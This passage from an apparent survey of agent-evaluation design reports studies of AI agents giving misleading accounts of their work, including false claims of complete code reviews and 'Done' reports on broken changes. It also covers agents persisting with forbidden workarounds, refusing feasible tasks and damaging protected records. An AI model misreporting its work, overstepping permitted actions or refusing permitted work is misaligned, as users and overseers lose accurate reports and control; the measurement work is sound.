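| What the report said about the gap | Share of incomplete reviews |
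|---|---|
| Falsely claimed a complete review | 52.8% |
| Did not mention the gap | 27.5% |
| Admitted the gap | 19.6% |

The first two groups, which the researchers call misleading, make up 80.4% of the incomplete reviews after rounding.

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed 76.8%, partly because many of them were working on the proofs, where the defects were harder to find. Agents that reported honestly had therefore not necessarily reviewed thoroughly, but they did let users know that the review was incomplete.

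In a separate experiment with six models, Smyth and colleagues required agents to delegate parts of the review to other agents. Agents then opened every file in a larger share of runs, but 83% to 100% of the incomplete reviews were still misleading, depending on the model.

These rates come from long, tedious tasks. Smyth and colleagues designed the scenarios to make thorough review difficult, and they report that simpler sets of files did not reliably produce overclaiming. Two studies of smaller coding tasks found much less overclaiming. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* confirmed only 13 cases in total. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) gave agents small repositories in which a shortcut could make the job look finished. For most of the 14 set-ups, none of the 12 runs involved both taking the shortcut and reporting the job as done.

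### Reports from real work

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, November 2026) examined 435 reports that coding agents gave developers during real work. The reports came from randomly chosen sessions in SWE-chat, a collection of conversations between developers and agents. One researcher labelled each report by comparing it with the records of the work, and another verified the labels. At least one claim was false or went beyond the evidence in 162 reports (37.24%).

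A long report can contain many claims, and a small mistake is enough to make it unfaithful, so the share of unfaithful reports is not the share of tasks that failed. In one session, an agent correctly created four to-do files but reported a total of 14 when there were 10.

Yang and colleagues separately studied 339 claims that agents had admitted were wrong or corrected after users challenged them. In 69.3% of these, the agent had overstated the success of its work. That share may be lower among all unfaithful claims, because the sample includes only errors that users caught, and users are more likely to notice a feature that doesn't work than a wrong explanation of why one does.

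Many of these agents had run real checks. One reported "Done" after running 225 tests, all of which passed, but it had sent the changes to the wrong branch, so the developer's pull request had not changed. Another tested a plugin with a stand-in for the program that would use it and told the user that the plugin would start without hanging. It hung as soon as the user tried it. A third reduced a code checker's output to a summary line that could appear even when the checker had found problems, and reported "All clean". A later check found a formatting error. If a task required only that the agent run a check and see it pass, the first two agents would have met the requirement.

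## Carrying state over from earlier steps and sessions

An agent's current step often depends on something that happened earlier, such as a value it saw twenty calls ago or a change another agent left half finished. Designers build tasks around four such dependencies, and an agent can avoid each of them.

| Demand | Example from the shop | What it should measure | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remember a value during a run | The customer mentions a spending limit once, and the agent needs it twenty calls later | Keeping track of information that is no longer in view | Saving the limit to a file |
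| Act on existing work | A draft refund for order 4417 already exists, for the wrong amount | Judging what to keep, repair or replace | Creating everything afresh, if the checker only looks for the right refund |
| Resume an interrupted session | Another agent cancelled six items and agreed with the customer to keep the rest | Continuing from earlier actions and decisions | Rereading the order, if it shows all that the next agent needs |
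| Reuse earlier lessons | An earlier task revealed that refunds over $200 need a manager's approval | Learning from experience | Discovering the rule again each time |

These shortcuts are often good practice, and a shop would be happy for its agent to write the limit down or look at the order again. The shortcuts matter when someone presents the score as evidence of memory or learning. The designer can block them, for example by limiting lookups, or report the score as a property of the agent and its harness together.

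Agents rely on the harness for much of their memory. In *MemGUI-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of phone tasks, agents retained no information without the components that keep recent steps available. Agents scored 16 to 40 percentage points lower on tasks that required carrying information from one app to another, though such tasks may also be harder in other ways.

### Tracking values that change

A note in a file is less useful if the value keeps changing, because the agent has to keep the note up to date. Anand and colleagues built their eight-operation tasks around this problem. Each task has one, two, four or eight registers, which are stored numbers from 0 to 7, and the agent sees their starting values once. At each operation it chooses among b candidates, where b is 2, 4 or 8. The right candidate has the code

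x mod b,

where x is the current value of the register that the operation reads. If x is 6 and there are four candidates, the agent needs the one with code 2. A correct choice adds a known amount to one of the registers, wrapping round to 0 after 7. A wrong choice ends the run, and so does an operation whose prerequisites are incomplete.

The feedback always gives the latest change. In one version it also repeats every current value, while in the other the agent must calculate them from the starting numbers and the changes so far. Both versions give enough information to complete the task, so they differ only in how much the agent must keep track of.

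The results for three of Anand and colleagues' simple programs show what the design can distinguish:

| Program | Weakness | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | None | Completed every task |
| Cache-2 | Remembers only two registers | Completed every task when the feedback repeated the values, but only about 1% of eight-register tasks when it did not |
| Scan-1 | Examines one candidate, then guesses | Completed under 1% of tasks with four candidates |

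The test can therefore distinguish a program that forgets from one that searches badly. It is less reliable for identifying why an unfamiliar agent failed, because the number of registers doesn't fix how much the agent has to remember. A program can remember less by planning every answer at the start, or by storing only each value's remainder after division by b. With two candidates, storing the remainder takes one bit per register instead of three.

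The registers must also matter to the task. In the sixteen-operation version, Anand and colleagues made every operation read the same register. Cache-2 then completed every task, although the tasks nominally had four or eight registers. When the researchers stopped the values from changing, a program that ignored all updates went from completing no tasks to completing all of them.

Anand and colleagues' odds of 1 in 16 and 1 in 70, for two layouts of equal depth, come from counting valid orders. Let N be the number of operations, d the depth (the length of the longest chain of prerequisites) and k = N/d. In the "chains" design, the operations form k separate chains of length d. In the "barriers" design, they form d layers of k operations, and each layer has to wait for the whole of the one before. For a random scheduler, which ignores prerequisites, the chance of success is the number of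 valid orders divided by N!, the number of all possible orders:

| Design | Valid orders | Chance of success | With N = 8 and d = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chains | N!/(d!)^k | 1/(d!)^k | 2,520 orders, 1/16 |
| Barriers | (k!)^d | (k!)^d/N! | 576 orders, 1/70 |

Depth is therefore hard to vary by itself. In the chains design, going from depth two to depth four cuts the number of valid orders from 2,520 to 70. If an agent does worse on deeper tasks, the cause may be the longer chains or the smaller number of valid orders.

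The trials with language models add little to this. A Qwen model with half a billion parameters completed none of 256 tasks and only 21 of 2,048 operations, so its success rate was zero in every comparison. GPT-6 Luna did better in a 24-run pilot with three runs of each version. As expected, it completed two of three tasks when the feedback repeated the values and none of three when it did not. But it also completed all three tasks with the longest chain and only two of three with no prerequisites.

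In 16 further runs, GPT-6 Luna completed eight tasks. Its success rate was 50 percentage points higher with eight candidates than with two, the same as the gain from repeating the values. Extra candidates are unlikely to make a task easier, and the trial used only two random versions of the tasks, too few to separate the effects of several features.

### Work that is already there

Many benchmarks start each task in a clean environment. In *ClawForge*, published in May 2026, Lai, Xia and colleagues (2026) instead generate tasks in which some of the work already exists and may be incomplete, stale or contradictory. Each task is a set of five parts,

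τ = (x, S₀, C*, ℰ, m),

where x is the instruction, S₀ the starting state, C* a list of reference commands, ℰ the checks and m a description of the task. The generator produces them together:

1. It takes a scenario template, such as an interrupted product release, and fills in details such as the city and the recipient of an email.
2. It sets up the starting state, which may include an out-of-date item on the to-do board.
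3. It writes the instruction.
4. It carries out the intended workflow to obtain the reference commands.
5. It creates the checks and records the description.

The benchmark has 362 tasks from 17 scenarios. Agents enter up to 25 commands, one at a time, to work with a to-do board, a calendar, email, files and other services.

In one task, about a release in New York, the next step is already on the board, a meeting is in the calendar and there are draft notes. The agent has to write the missing handoff file and email a recap to the manager without changing the existing setup. In a Seattle task, the next step on the board is out of date, so the agent has to retire it, create the correct one and add a matching calendar event.

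The checker looks at the end state and a log of the agent's effects, such as files created and emails sent, so different sequences of commands can pass. In the New York task, it requires the original board item and meeting to remain, allows no second copies, and looks for the new file and email. An agent that ignored the existing work and rebuilt everything would produce all the right items but fail because of the duplicates. (Protecting data unrelated to the task is a separate demand.)

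The scores varied far more between scenarios than between models:

| Scenario | What the agent must do | Range across seven models |
|---|---|---|
| Already done | Confirm that the setup is right and send a recap | 90–100% |
| Duplicate avoidance | Keep the existing setup and choose the right review slot | 80–100% |
| Interrupted workflow | Add what is missing and leave the rest | 17–90% |
| Wrong-state replacement | Retire the stale item, then create its replacement | 0–17% |

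Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest overall score, at 45.3%, and Kimi-K2.5 the lowest, at 35.9%. The other five models scored between 38.7% and 42.3%, but Lai and colleagues give no confidence intervals, so the five can't be ranked reliably. All seven models are now several generations old. Many failures came close to passing. GPT-5.3-Codex satisfied 82% of the weighted checks on average but passed every check in only 40.6% of tasks.

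Lai and colleagues attribute the wide range of pass rates on interrupted workflows to whether an agent inspected the existing state before acting. That can't fully explain the results, because Opus 4.6 passed 90% of the interrupted workflows but only 2% of the replacement tasks, where inspection should help just as much. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 33% and 17%, respectively. Opus may have been more inclined to leave existing items alone, which is right in the New York task but wrong in the Seattle one. A benchmark that only tested for duplicates would reward that habit.

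The checks may also make replacing a stale item look harder than it is. In a similar task, set in Paris, the checks require the agent to mark at least one item as completed and create a new one. An agent that corrected the stale item in place would presumably fail, even if the board ended up with the right next step.

### Taking over unfinished work

When a session is interrupted, the files show what has changed but often not why, or what the previous agent had already tried. KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, measured how much that missing history matters. They interrupted a coding agent during 75 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, at points such as its first source code edit or its first edit after a failed test, which produced 181 partly finished repositories. A second agent then took over each one with the files alone, or with the files and a log, summary or structured notes from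 the first agent.

The table compares the files alone with the full log. An event is one action by the agent or one result from a tool.

| Second agent | Tasks solved: files only → with log | Median events: files only → with log |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 46.4 → 52.5% | 99 → 41 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 42.5 → 49.2% | 49 → 21 |
| Devstral Small 2 | 34.3 → 49.2% | 175 → 73 |

Agents could often succeed by rereading the files, but this took more than twice as many events as using the log. Summaries and notes cut events by 20% to 46%, less than the log did. If a task has no tight limit on steps, an agent can therefore succeed without the history, and a pass-or-fail score won't show the extra work.

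Another weakness of these scores is that the first agent had already solved the problem in 61 of the 181 repositories, so a second agent that changed nothing would score 33.7%. Devstral scored barely more than that with the files alone. In the 110 repositories where the first agent had left the problem unsolved but broken nothing, agents with only the files succeeded 13.6% to 23.6% of the time. The most helpful form of history raised this to between 23.6% and 28.2%, depending on the model.

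A designer can check in advance whether a task needs its history. In *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs*, Li, Maeda and colleagues (2026) tested models on candidate tasks with only the final request, only the user's messages or only the required answer format. If a model could succeed with so little, the task did not depend on the history. They also tested each task with the full history to check that the target was attainable. Of 1,130 candidates, 739 passed the screening.

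In some of these tasks, the first agent has already changed a delivery address in a simulated order service. The checker examines both the second agent's report and its tool calls, because an agent can correctly report that the change is done and still repeat it.

Li and colleagues then gave the models either the end of the original transcript or a structured record of the same length, which listed facts, commitments, completed actions and remaining work. All six models met every criterion more often with the structured record. GPT-5.4's rate rose from 44.7% to 52.1%. With the complete history it reached 57.9%, the highest of any model, so agents often failed to continue correctly even with all of it. GPT-5.4 may have had an advantage over the other five because it generated the candidate tasks and helped to screen them.

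### Learning from one task to the next

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *LifelongAgentBench*, made an early attempt to test learning over a sequence of tasks. Their benchmark, from May 2025, has 1,396 tasks that use a database, an operating system or a knowledge graph, and agents take the tasks in a fixed order. The tasks depend on each other through shared skills, such as grouping database records or changing file permissions. Zheng and colleagues measure how closely tasks m and n are related with

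2aₘaₙ/(aₘ + aₙ),

where aₘ is the share of m's skills that n also uses, and aₙ is the share of n's skills that m also uses. If one task has four skills, the other has five and they have two in common, the result is about 0.44.

The harness deletes the database tables after every task and starts each operating-system task in a fresh container, so an agent can't find earlier work in the environment and its mistakes can't spoil later tasks. To test whether experience helped, Zheng and colleagues included up to 64 of the agent's most recent successful runs in the prompt.

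Carrying over earlier runs raised Llama-3.1-8B's success on database tasks from 19% to 78%. On operating-system tasks, its success rose from 43% to 50% with 4 or 16 earlier runs, but fell to 42–44% with more. On knowledge-graph tasks, one earlier run raised its success from 28% to 35%, and 16 runs exceeded the available memory.

Stronger models often had little to gain from earlier runs. Qwen2.5-32B completed 82% of the database tasks without them and between 71% and 77% with them. An agent that already has the skills can pass such a sequence of tasks without learning from it. Some of Llama's large gain may also have come from copying the expected answer format, since a Qwen model of similar size scored 74% without examples.

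Task order also affects results. In *PATH-Bench*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave four agents the same 50 tasks from LifelongAgentBench in two different orders. The agent with the best average score in one order came last in the other. This was a small preliminary test, with three runs of each order, but it is enough to cast doubt on rankings from a single fixed sequence.

In newer benchmarks, later tasks depend on earlier ones through more than shared skills. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) arranges assignments written by professionals into five-level ladders, in which tasks are also linked by data and strategies. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents ReScopeBench, which also changes the environment without telling the agent. For example, a delivery folder might move while the delivery rules stay the same. The benchmark has 352 tasks in 18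 simulated environments and 26 such changes.

Each model works through every sequence twice. In one version it keeps its notes and can look up earlier work, and in the other the harness clears both after each task. The designers limit the resources that lookups and actions can use, so that agents can complete the task and correct an outdated fact but cannot search everything again.

With experience, Gemini-4-Argon's average score rose from 25.9 to 81.1 out of 100, and Claude Opus 5.5's rose from 21.9 to 75.0. The size of these gains depends on the limits, because an agent with looser limits could rediscover more of what it needed.

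Agents were slower to update their notes. After the first task affected by a change, no model had correctly recorded more than 37.6% of the new information. An agent can complete that task by finding the new folder and still leave the old path in its notes, so Huang and colleagues score the notes separately. GPT-6 Astra graded every model's notes, including its own, against a reference.

They also followed 487 cases in which an agent had recorded the old facts correctly before a change. Over the next four tasks, the share of new facts in the notes rose from 21% to 65%, while 88% to 91% of still-valid facts remained correct. Some of the delay was unavoidable, since an agent can't record a change before a task reveals it.

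### Tools that later tasks inherit

Some agents write small programs as they work and save them as tools for later tasks. *Beyond Task Completion* (Kaliyev and Maryanskyy, 2026) tested the quality of these saved tools. The eleven tasks in each session share a tool library, which the harness resets between sessions. Two tasks need a capability that the library lacks, and two others give the agent a chance to reuse that capability. The rest cover the tools provided at the start, combinations of tools, an earlier requirement and unusual inputs.

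Agents based on Claude Haiku 4.5 saved 222 tools using three methods of tool creation. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy tested each tool on new inputs for the capability it was meant to provide, and 215 (96.8%) failed every correctness test. The sessions that produced these tools still completed 31% to 34% of the tasks that could be checked automatically. In the main experiment, agents that created no tools completed 33.7%.

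The completion score therefore did not reveal that the library was faulty. Success on these tasks also seems not to have depended much on building a good library, although the study was too small to rule out differences of several points. A tool can work on the agent's current example but fail on others, so later tasks need different inputs to expose the fault.

Such a high failure rate also raises doubts about the tests. They are passable, since Kaliyev and Maryanskyy show that hand-written tools pass all 16 sets, and for one capability the agent's own tool passed every correctness test in all three runs. But some of the agent's other tools may have failed because they returned results in a format the tests did not expect.

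## Testing whether the agent stops at the right time

Most agents decide for themselves when a task is over. Suppose a customer asks the shop's agent to refund order 4417 and confirm the refund by email. The run can go in four ways:

| Case | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Stops with the task done | Issues the refund, sends the email and finishes |
| Stops too early | Issues the refund and finishes without sending the email |
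| Continues after success | Sends the email, then sends it again to be sure |
| Continues when success is impossible | Finds that `issue_refund` is unavailable and keeps trying other tools instead of telling the customer |

A checker that looks only for a refund and an email would not detect a second email. It would also fail an agent that promptly reports the problem when `issue_refund` is unavailable.

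An evaluation needs separate scores for reaching the goal and for stopping there. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) tested ten models that act in simulated physical environments. Some often used up their budget without reporting that they had finished, including in episodes where they had reached the goal. Agents also reported success falsely, and depending on the model, 65% to 88% of these false reports came when the agent had made no progress. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) counts an agent as continuing after success only if it gives its final answer and then keeps reasoning or calling tools. This definition misses agents that complete the work but never give an answer.

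### Why an impossible task needs a feasible twin

An agent that refuses everything gets a perfect score on a test made only of infeasible tasks. Ordinary benchmarks have the opposite bias, because an agent that never gives up loses nothing. A designer can correct both by pairing each infeasible task with a feasible twin. The customer's request is the same in both, but `issue_refund` works in one and is missing in the other. To pass the pair, the agent must issue the refund when it can and report the problem when it can't. (Impossible tasks can also expose agents that cheat to pass, which is a different use.)

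*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 263 such pairs, each made by changing only the instruction, the environment or the tools. An agent that always acts or always refuses fails every pair. An agent that acts at random with probability *p* passes a pair with probability *p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 25%. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs, and 13 models passed fewer than half.

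The checker for tasks that change something reads both the log of tool calls and the agent's final message. When asked to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure, some agents cancelled first, found no suitable seat and told the customer that the rebooking had failed. This left the customer without a flight, although the message alone looks like a sensible refusal.

These scores measure more than stopping. In 166 of the 263 pairs, the reason to hold back is visible in the request or the list of tools before the agent does anything, so the agent has to decide whether to start. In the other 97, the reason appears only after the agent has started working. An agent can also fail a pair because it lacks the skill for the feasible task. Liu and colleagues therefore report a second rate, which covers only the pairs whose feasible task the agent completed.

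*HERA* (Luo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) generates twins automatically. One model proposes a task, and another must complete it with the available tools. Other models then propose a change to the environment that would make the same request impossible. Reviewer models check that the change makes sense and look for any remaining way to complete the request.

The researchers used the pairs to improve a harness. An automated process rewrote its prompts, tools and control logic, while the model, GPT-5.6 Luna, stayed the same. On 60 new pairs that the researchers had reviewed by hand, the agent correctly refused 83.3% of the infeasible tasks, up from 61.7%, and completed 76.7% of their feasible twins, up from 68.3%. The increase in completion is only five tasks and could be due to chance, but completion should have fallen if the new harness had simply made the agent quicker to quit.

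### Removing the tools a task needs

In May 2026, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, made infeasible tasks out of four existing benchmarks that give the agent a fixed list of tools. Their method has three steps:

1. Three strong models attempt each task, and the researchers keep the tasks that all three complete.
2. They find the tools that every successful run used.
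3. They remove those tools.

If one agent starts the refund with `lookup_order` and another with `find_customer`, but both finish with `issue_refund`, then `issue_refund` is the tool to remove. In symbols, if *T* is the full list and *S*₁, *S*₂ and *S*₃ are the sets of tools the three models used, the agent is left with

*T* \ (*S*₁ ∩ *S*₂ ∩ *S*₃).

The method fails when all three models happen to choose the same tool even though another would also work. Two people checked 283 of the 1,036 tasks and judged 94.7% to be truly infeasible. In 8 of the 15 exceptions, a remaining tool could do the job. One task, for example, no longer had a dictionary but still had a wiki and a search engine.

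The prompt told agents to judge first whether the task was feasible, and to reply with "STOP" and a reason if a required tool was missing. It forbade workarounds and answers from memory. Agents often went ahead anyway, as these results for five of the nine models show:

| Model | Original tasks completed | Infeasible tasks continued | Average tokens if it stopped | Average tokens if it continued |
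|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 51.1% | 23.5% | 1,300 | 6,000 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 50.1% | 24.3% | 1,700 | 3,900 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 59.0% | 44.7% | 2,700 | 7,200 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 59.6% | 54.6% | 3,000 | 8,800 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 57.9% | 73.9% | 1,800 | 8,900 |

Across all nine models, runs that failed late used on average 2.3 to 5 times as many tokens as runs that stopped. But the two averages come from different tasks, and a model may stop more often on tasks that would have been short anyway. Better detection might therefore save fewer tokens than the ratio implies.

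GPT-5.5 and GPT-OSS-120B continued least often, but they also completed the fewest original tasks. Cheng and colleagues take GPT-5.5's low continuation rate as a sign that it is better at telling feasible tasks from infeasible ones, but it may just stop more readily. They do not report the share of feasible tasks on which each model wrongly stopped, which would help to settle this.

Their combined score, which counts both completed feasible tasks and correctly refused infeasible ones, doesn't remove the problem. The τ-bench part has 165 feasible and 107 infeasible tasks, so an agent that always stopped would score 39.3%. None of the nine models scored more than 37.1%. If the researchers scored the tasks in pairs, an agent that always stopped would get zero, because it would fail the feasible task in each pair.

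The same doubt applies to their result for teams of two models, one that plans the work and one that carries it out. The best team continued on only 2.6% of the infeasible tasks, but they ran the teams only on infeasible tasks, so a planner that rejected every task would have scored perfectly. Planning first may well reveal a missing tool sooner, as Cheng and colleagues suggest, but this result doesn't show that it does.

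Cheng and colleagues read 100 of the runs in which an agent continued, and in 91 of them the agent answered without calling any of the required tools. They suspect that the models had memorised answers from the public benchmarks, and they count hundreds of infeasible tasks that agents "correctly completed". Those counts can't be right, because they equal the total number of continued runs for every model and benchmark, which would leave no failed runs for calculating the cost of failure.

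Wang and colleagues ran a version of *Hell or High Water* in which none of the available functions could solve the problem. Llama 3.3 gave up before its turns ran out much more often than Qwen 2.5, which generally kept going.

### Requiring evidence before the agent stops

To prevent an agent from stopping too early, a harness can demand evidence that the work is complete. Liu (2026), in *When May an Agent Stop?*, tested a rule of this kind in August 2026. Before finishing, the agent submits a list of claims, each with a value, the tool results that support it and the calculation that produced it. A program accepts the list only if it passes these checks:

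- The claims cover every part of the answer that the task requires.
- Each supporting result exists, came from a successful call, and concerns the right item and dates.
- Repeating the calculation gives the same value.

Suppose the customer asks how much the shop has refunded on order 4417. The agent claims $40 and cites refunds of $25 and $15. If the $15 refund belongs to order 4471, the program rejects the claim, returns the reason and prompts the agent to continue.

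Liu tested the rule on 24 synthetic data tasks, starting each from two checkpoints, or saved points in a run. At the complete checkpoint, the agent already had all the evidence and needed to stop. At the incomplete one, something was missing or wrong, but the agent could still fix it. As with infeasible tasks, the pairing matters because a rule that never let the agent stop would prevent every premature stop and fail only at the complete checkpoints.

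The main analysis covers 22 of the tasks, with three runs from each checkpoint:

| What decided whether to stop | Premature stops (of 66) | Needless continuing (of 66) | Runs completed with support (of 132) |
|---|---|---|---|
| An existing critic program | 47 | 0 | 84 |
| The same critic, with one recovery attempt | 40 | 0 | 92 |
| A model that read the whole trajectory | 18 | 21 | 64 |
| The evidence rule | 0 | 0 | 97 |

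In Liu's main comparison, the agent stopped prematurely in 40 of 66 runs under the critic with a recovery attempt, and never under the evidence rule. The agent planned separately under each, so these are not the same runs before and after a change. The zero also follows almost directly from the design, because Liu defines a premature stop as finishing without support, and the rule doesn't let an agent finish without it.

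The number of completed runs is more informative. Both set-ups stopped correctly in all 66 runs from complete checkpoints, so in the runs from incomplete checkpoints, the evidence rule must have led to 31 supported completions and the critic to 26. The other 35 runs under the evidence rule ended without an accepted answer. The rule thus replaced most of the unsupported answers with no answer, which is safer for the user but doesn't complete the task.

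On average, a run with the rule took 0.90 more decisions, 4,653 more tokens and 2.34 more seconds than one with the critic, and cost about a quarter of a cent more. Someone also has to specify in advance what a complete answer contains and which calculations are valid. If the shop's specification omits the confirmation email, an agent can satisfy the rule without sending it.

### Predicting that a run will fail

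A feasible task can become impossible for an agent that has made a mistake it can't undo or has too little budget left. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) tested whether agents recognise this in four environments, which were box-pushing puzzles, search questions, software repairs and a simulated warehouse. The researchers recorded each run without enforcing a budget, then replayed it up to each turn and asked the same model how much more budget it would need to finish. The model could give a range or answer that it couldn't finish within the budget.

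The researchers then calculated what would have happened if the harness had ended each run at the first "impossible":

| Model | Tokens saved in failed runs | Failed runs cut short | False alarms in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 64.1% | 124 of 215 | 6.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.7% | 123 of 221 | 2.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.6% | 101 of 183 | 3.3% |
| Qwen3 235B | 38.8% | 140 of 306 | 4.9% |
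| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28.2% | 62 of 169 | 2.2% |

The researchers calculated the false-alarm rate as a share of the points at which they questioned the model, not as a share of runs. Since one false alarm ends a run, the share of successful runs lost can be higher. Lin and colleagues report an overall drop of 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points in the success rate. The reported savings cover only failed runs and leave out the computation needed to question the model at every turn.

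Most warnings came late. On failed runs, models still rated the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. The policy saved most on the warehouse and software tasks and almost nothing on the search questions, which most models finished in fewer than four turns. Models that were good at the tasks were not always good at predicting failure. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 completed the most software repairs, but Gemini 3.1 Pro predicted more accurately which attempts would succeed.

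Training can also teach a model to give up. When Lin and colleagues trained a small model with reinforcement learning alone, it either called every run impossible or gave answers in an invalid format. When it learned from worked examples first, further training improved its estimates.

### How a harness decides that a run is over

An agent's decision to stop takes effect only when the harness recognises it, and harnesses do this in different ways. Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, reviewed 17 widely used agent frameworks in September 2026. In 13, a signal from the model normally ends the run. Three rely on the software's own rules or records instead, and the documentation for the remaining one was unclear. The researchers chose the frameworks for variety, so these numbers don't show how common each method is overall.

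| What ends the run | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The agent writes an agreed phrase | The agent forgets the phrase or uses it too soon |
| The agent sends a message without calling a tool | A progress update in the middle of the task ends the run |
| The agent calls a "finish" tool | The agent calls it with work still to do |
| The software's own record shows that the required steps are complete | Someone has to define those steps for each task |
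| The agent reaches a limit on turns or time | The limit doesn't show whether the task is complete |

In one telecom task from τ²-bench, the agent had to raise a connection's speed to at least 200 megabits per second. The agent measured 27.5 but called the finish tool anyway, and the harness ended the run.

To test how well models track their progress, Wang and colleagues had agents label each message to the customer with the current stage of the task. GPT-5.5 chose the right label 99% of the time before it acted and 87% of the time after it finished, but only 12% of the time in between. Most models' errors in the middle of a task were labels for an earlier stage, and such errors would be more likely to prolong a run than to end it early.

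GPT-6 Astra correctly labelled every message in the middle of a task, but only 48% of those after the task was complete. These figures ignore some extra formatting that the strict version of the test rejected. In 60 of its 70 errors after completion, either the customer had not yet confirmed that the problem was solved or the task had ended with a transfer to a human. An agent that waits for the customer to confirm a fix is arguably being careful, so the test may overstate how often Astra fails to recognise success.

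The choice of stopping rule can change a benchmark's results considerably. Wang and colleagues ran eight models on 12 two-step tasks under four set-ups:

| Set-up | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| The agent must label its messages, and a missing label ends the run | 40.8% |
| A message without a tool call returns control to the user | 53.8% |
| The software tracks the steps and asks the agent to continue | 40.8% |
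| The software tracks the steps, asks the agent to continue and lets it use default values for missing details | 81.1% |

When labels were required, 22.7% of runs ended because the agent left one out, and only 1.6% because it claimed too soon that it had finished. A benchmark with this harness would record many missing labels as failed tasks. The two versions in which the software tracked the steps differed only in the wording of the message to the agent, yet agents completed twice as many tasks in one as in the other. A high score may therefore depend as much on the permission to use defaults as on the stopping rule. To compare models fairly, evaluators need to use the same harness and messages for all of them and report why each run ended.

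### Step and time limits

Without a limit, an agent can repeat the same tool calls forever. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) lists the usual safeguards, including limits on turns, time, retries and spending. Wang and colleagues treat such limits only as a backstop.

A limit can also be a task feature, and what it measures depends on how tight it is. The refund task takes two calls, one for the refund and one for the email. Suppose `issue_refund` fails once with an error saying that no money has moved, so the agent needs three:

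| Limit | What the task tests |
|---|---|
| 2 calls | Nothing useful, because no agent can complete it |
| 3 calls | Whether the agent can finish without a single unnecessary call |
| 6 calls | Whether the agent can finish with some room for checking |
| 50 calls | Mostly whether it avoids endless loops |

A tight limit measures efficiency, but readers can mistake the resulting failures for a lack of skill. In the box-pushing puzzles, Lin and colleagues count a run that uses more than 2,500 tokens as a failure, so an agent that explains each move at length could fail a puzzle it knows how to solve. Tight limits also penalise an agent for rereading a record before it finishes, a habit that other tasks are designed to encourage. Whether an agent meets a time limit also depends on the speed of the tools and of the servers that run the model. A 20-minute limit would fail every agent on Bercovich's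 Windows XP task, because the installer alone takes longer.

Evaluators can tell whether a turn limit affected the results by counting the runs that reach it. Cheng and colleagues allowed between 10 and 15 turns, depending on the benchmark. Fewer than 1.3% of runs reached the limit on two of their benchmarks and none did on the other two, so the limit can't explain much of the failure they observed. On an infeasible task, evaluators should record a run that ends at the limit separately from one in which the agent stops and reports the problem, even though both leave the task undone.

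Evaluators can also record runs without enforcing a limit, as Lin and colleagues did, and apply different limits afterwards. This shows how many tasks an agent would complete within each limit and separates slow agents from those that never succeed. The method works only if the agent doesn't know about the limit, because an agent that knows it has three calls left may skip a check it would otherwise have made.

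## Forbidden actions and things the agent must not change

An agent can sometimes finish a task by doing something it has no right to do. To test whether it will, a designer forbids the easiest route but leaves it open. Suppose the shop gives only store credit for returns after 30 days, and the customer asks for a late cash refund on order 4417. `issue_refund` still works, and calling it would give the customer exactly what they want. The same idea works with other people's records and with refused permissions:

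| Design | Tempting wrong action | Permitted action |
|---|---|---|
| A rule forbids an action that would work | Issue the cash refund | Offer store credit |
| A record belongs to someone else | Delete a colleague's draft refund that is in the way | Leave the draft alone and report the problem |
| A manager denies permission but suggests a fallback | Issue the refund anyway | Use the fallback |

The first design comes from *How to Arbitrarily Increase the Difficulty of Agent Evaluation Sets*, which also describes a software task in which a network install is denied but an offline fallback is available.

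The forbidden action has to work when the agent tries it. If `issue_refund` rejects late refunds by itself, the agent can't break the rule, and the task only measures how it responds to an error message. To have a fair chance to comply, the agent must also be able to find the rule before it acts and tell that it covers the order. If ownership matters, a tool or document must show who owns the record. If two instructions conflict, the agent needs to know which takes priority. The checker must accept the permitted result, even when it leaves the customer without a refund.

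*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) contains 97 workplace scenarios, each with a protected item, such as another team's running job or a mailbox that the company must preserve for a lawsuit. The agent can fully reach the goal only by interfering with that item, so the best permitted outcome is to stop slightly short of the goal and report back. A control version has no rule against interfering, which exposes agents that are simply too cautious.

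### Checking that nothing else changed

A checker that looks for one forbidden action will miss any damage the designer didn't foresee. A broader check lists the permitted changes, compares the state before and after the run, and fails the run if it finds any other change.

Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026), in *Agent-Diff*, used this method for 224 tasks in simulated copies of Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar. Their checker works in four steps:

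1. It copies every database table before the agent starts and again after it finishes.
2. It compares the copies to find Δ*S*, the set of records that the agent added, deleted or modified.
3. It compares Δ*S* with *A*, the task's list of required changes, which gives the number of records each change should affect.
4. It ignores the fields in a list *F*, such as the time of the last update, and gives a score of zero if any other change remains unexplained.

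In symbols, the run has no side effects if

Δ*S* \ cover(*A*, *F*) = ∅,

where cover(*A*, *F*) is the set of changes that the two lists account for. To pass, the run must also satisfy every requirement in *A*. In one task, the agent has to delete a misfiled document and tag the correctly filed copy. If it does both but also deletes a third file, it scores zero. An agent that meets eight of a task's ten requirements normally gets partial credit, but it loses all of it after one unexpected deletion.

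Nine older models scored between 38.0 and 88.1 out of 100 without documentation for the services. These scores combine unfinished work with unwanted changes, so they don't show which models were careless with other people's data. Reporting the unwanted changes separately would make that clear.

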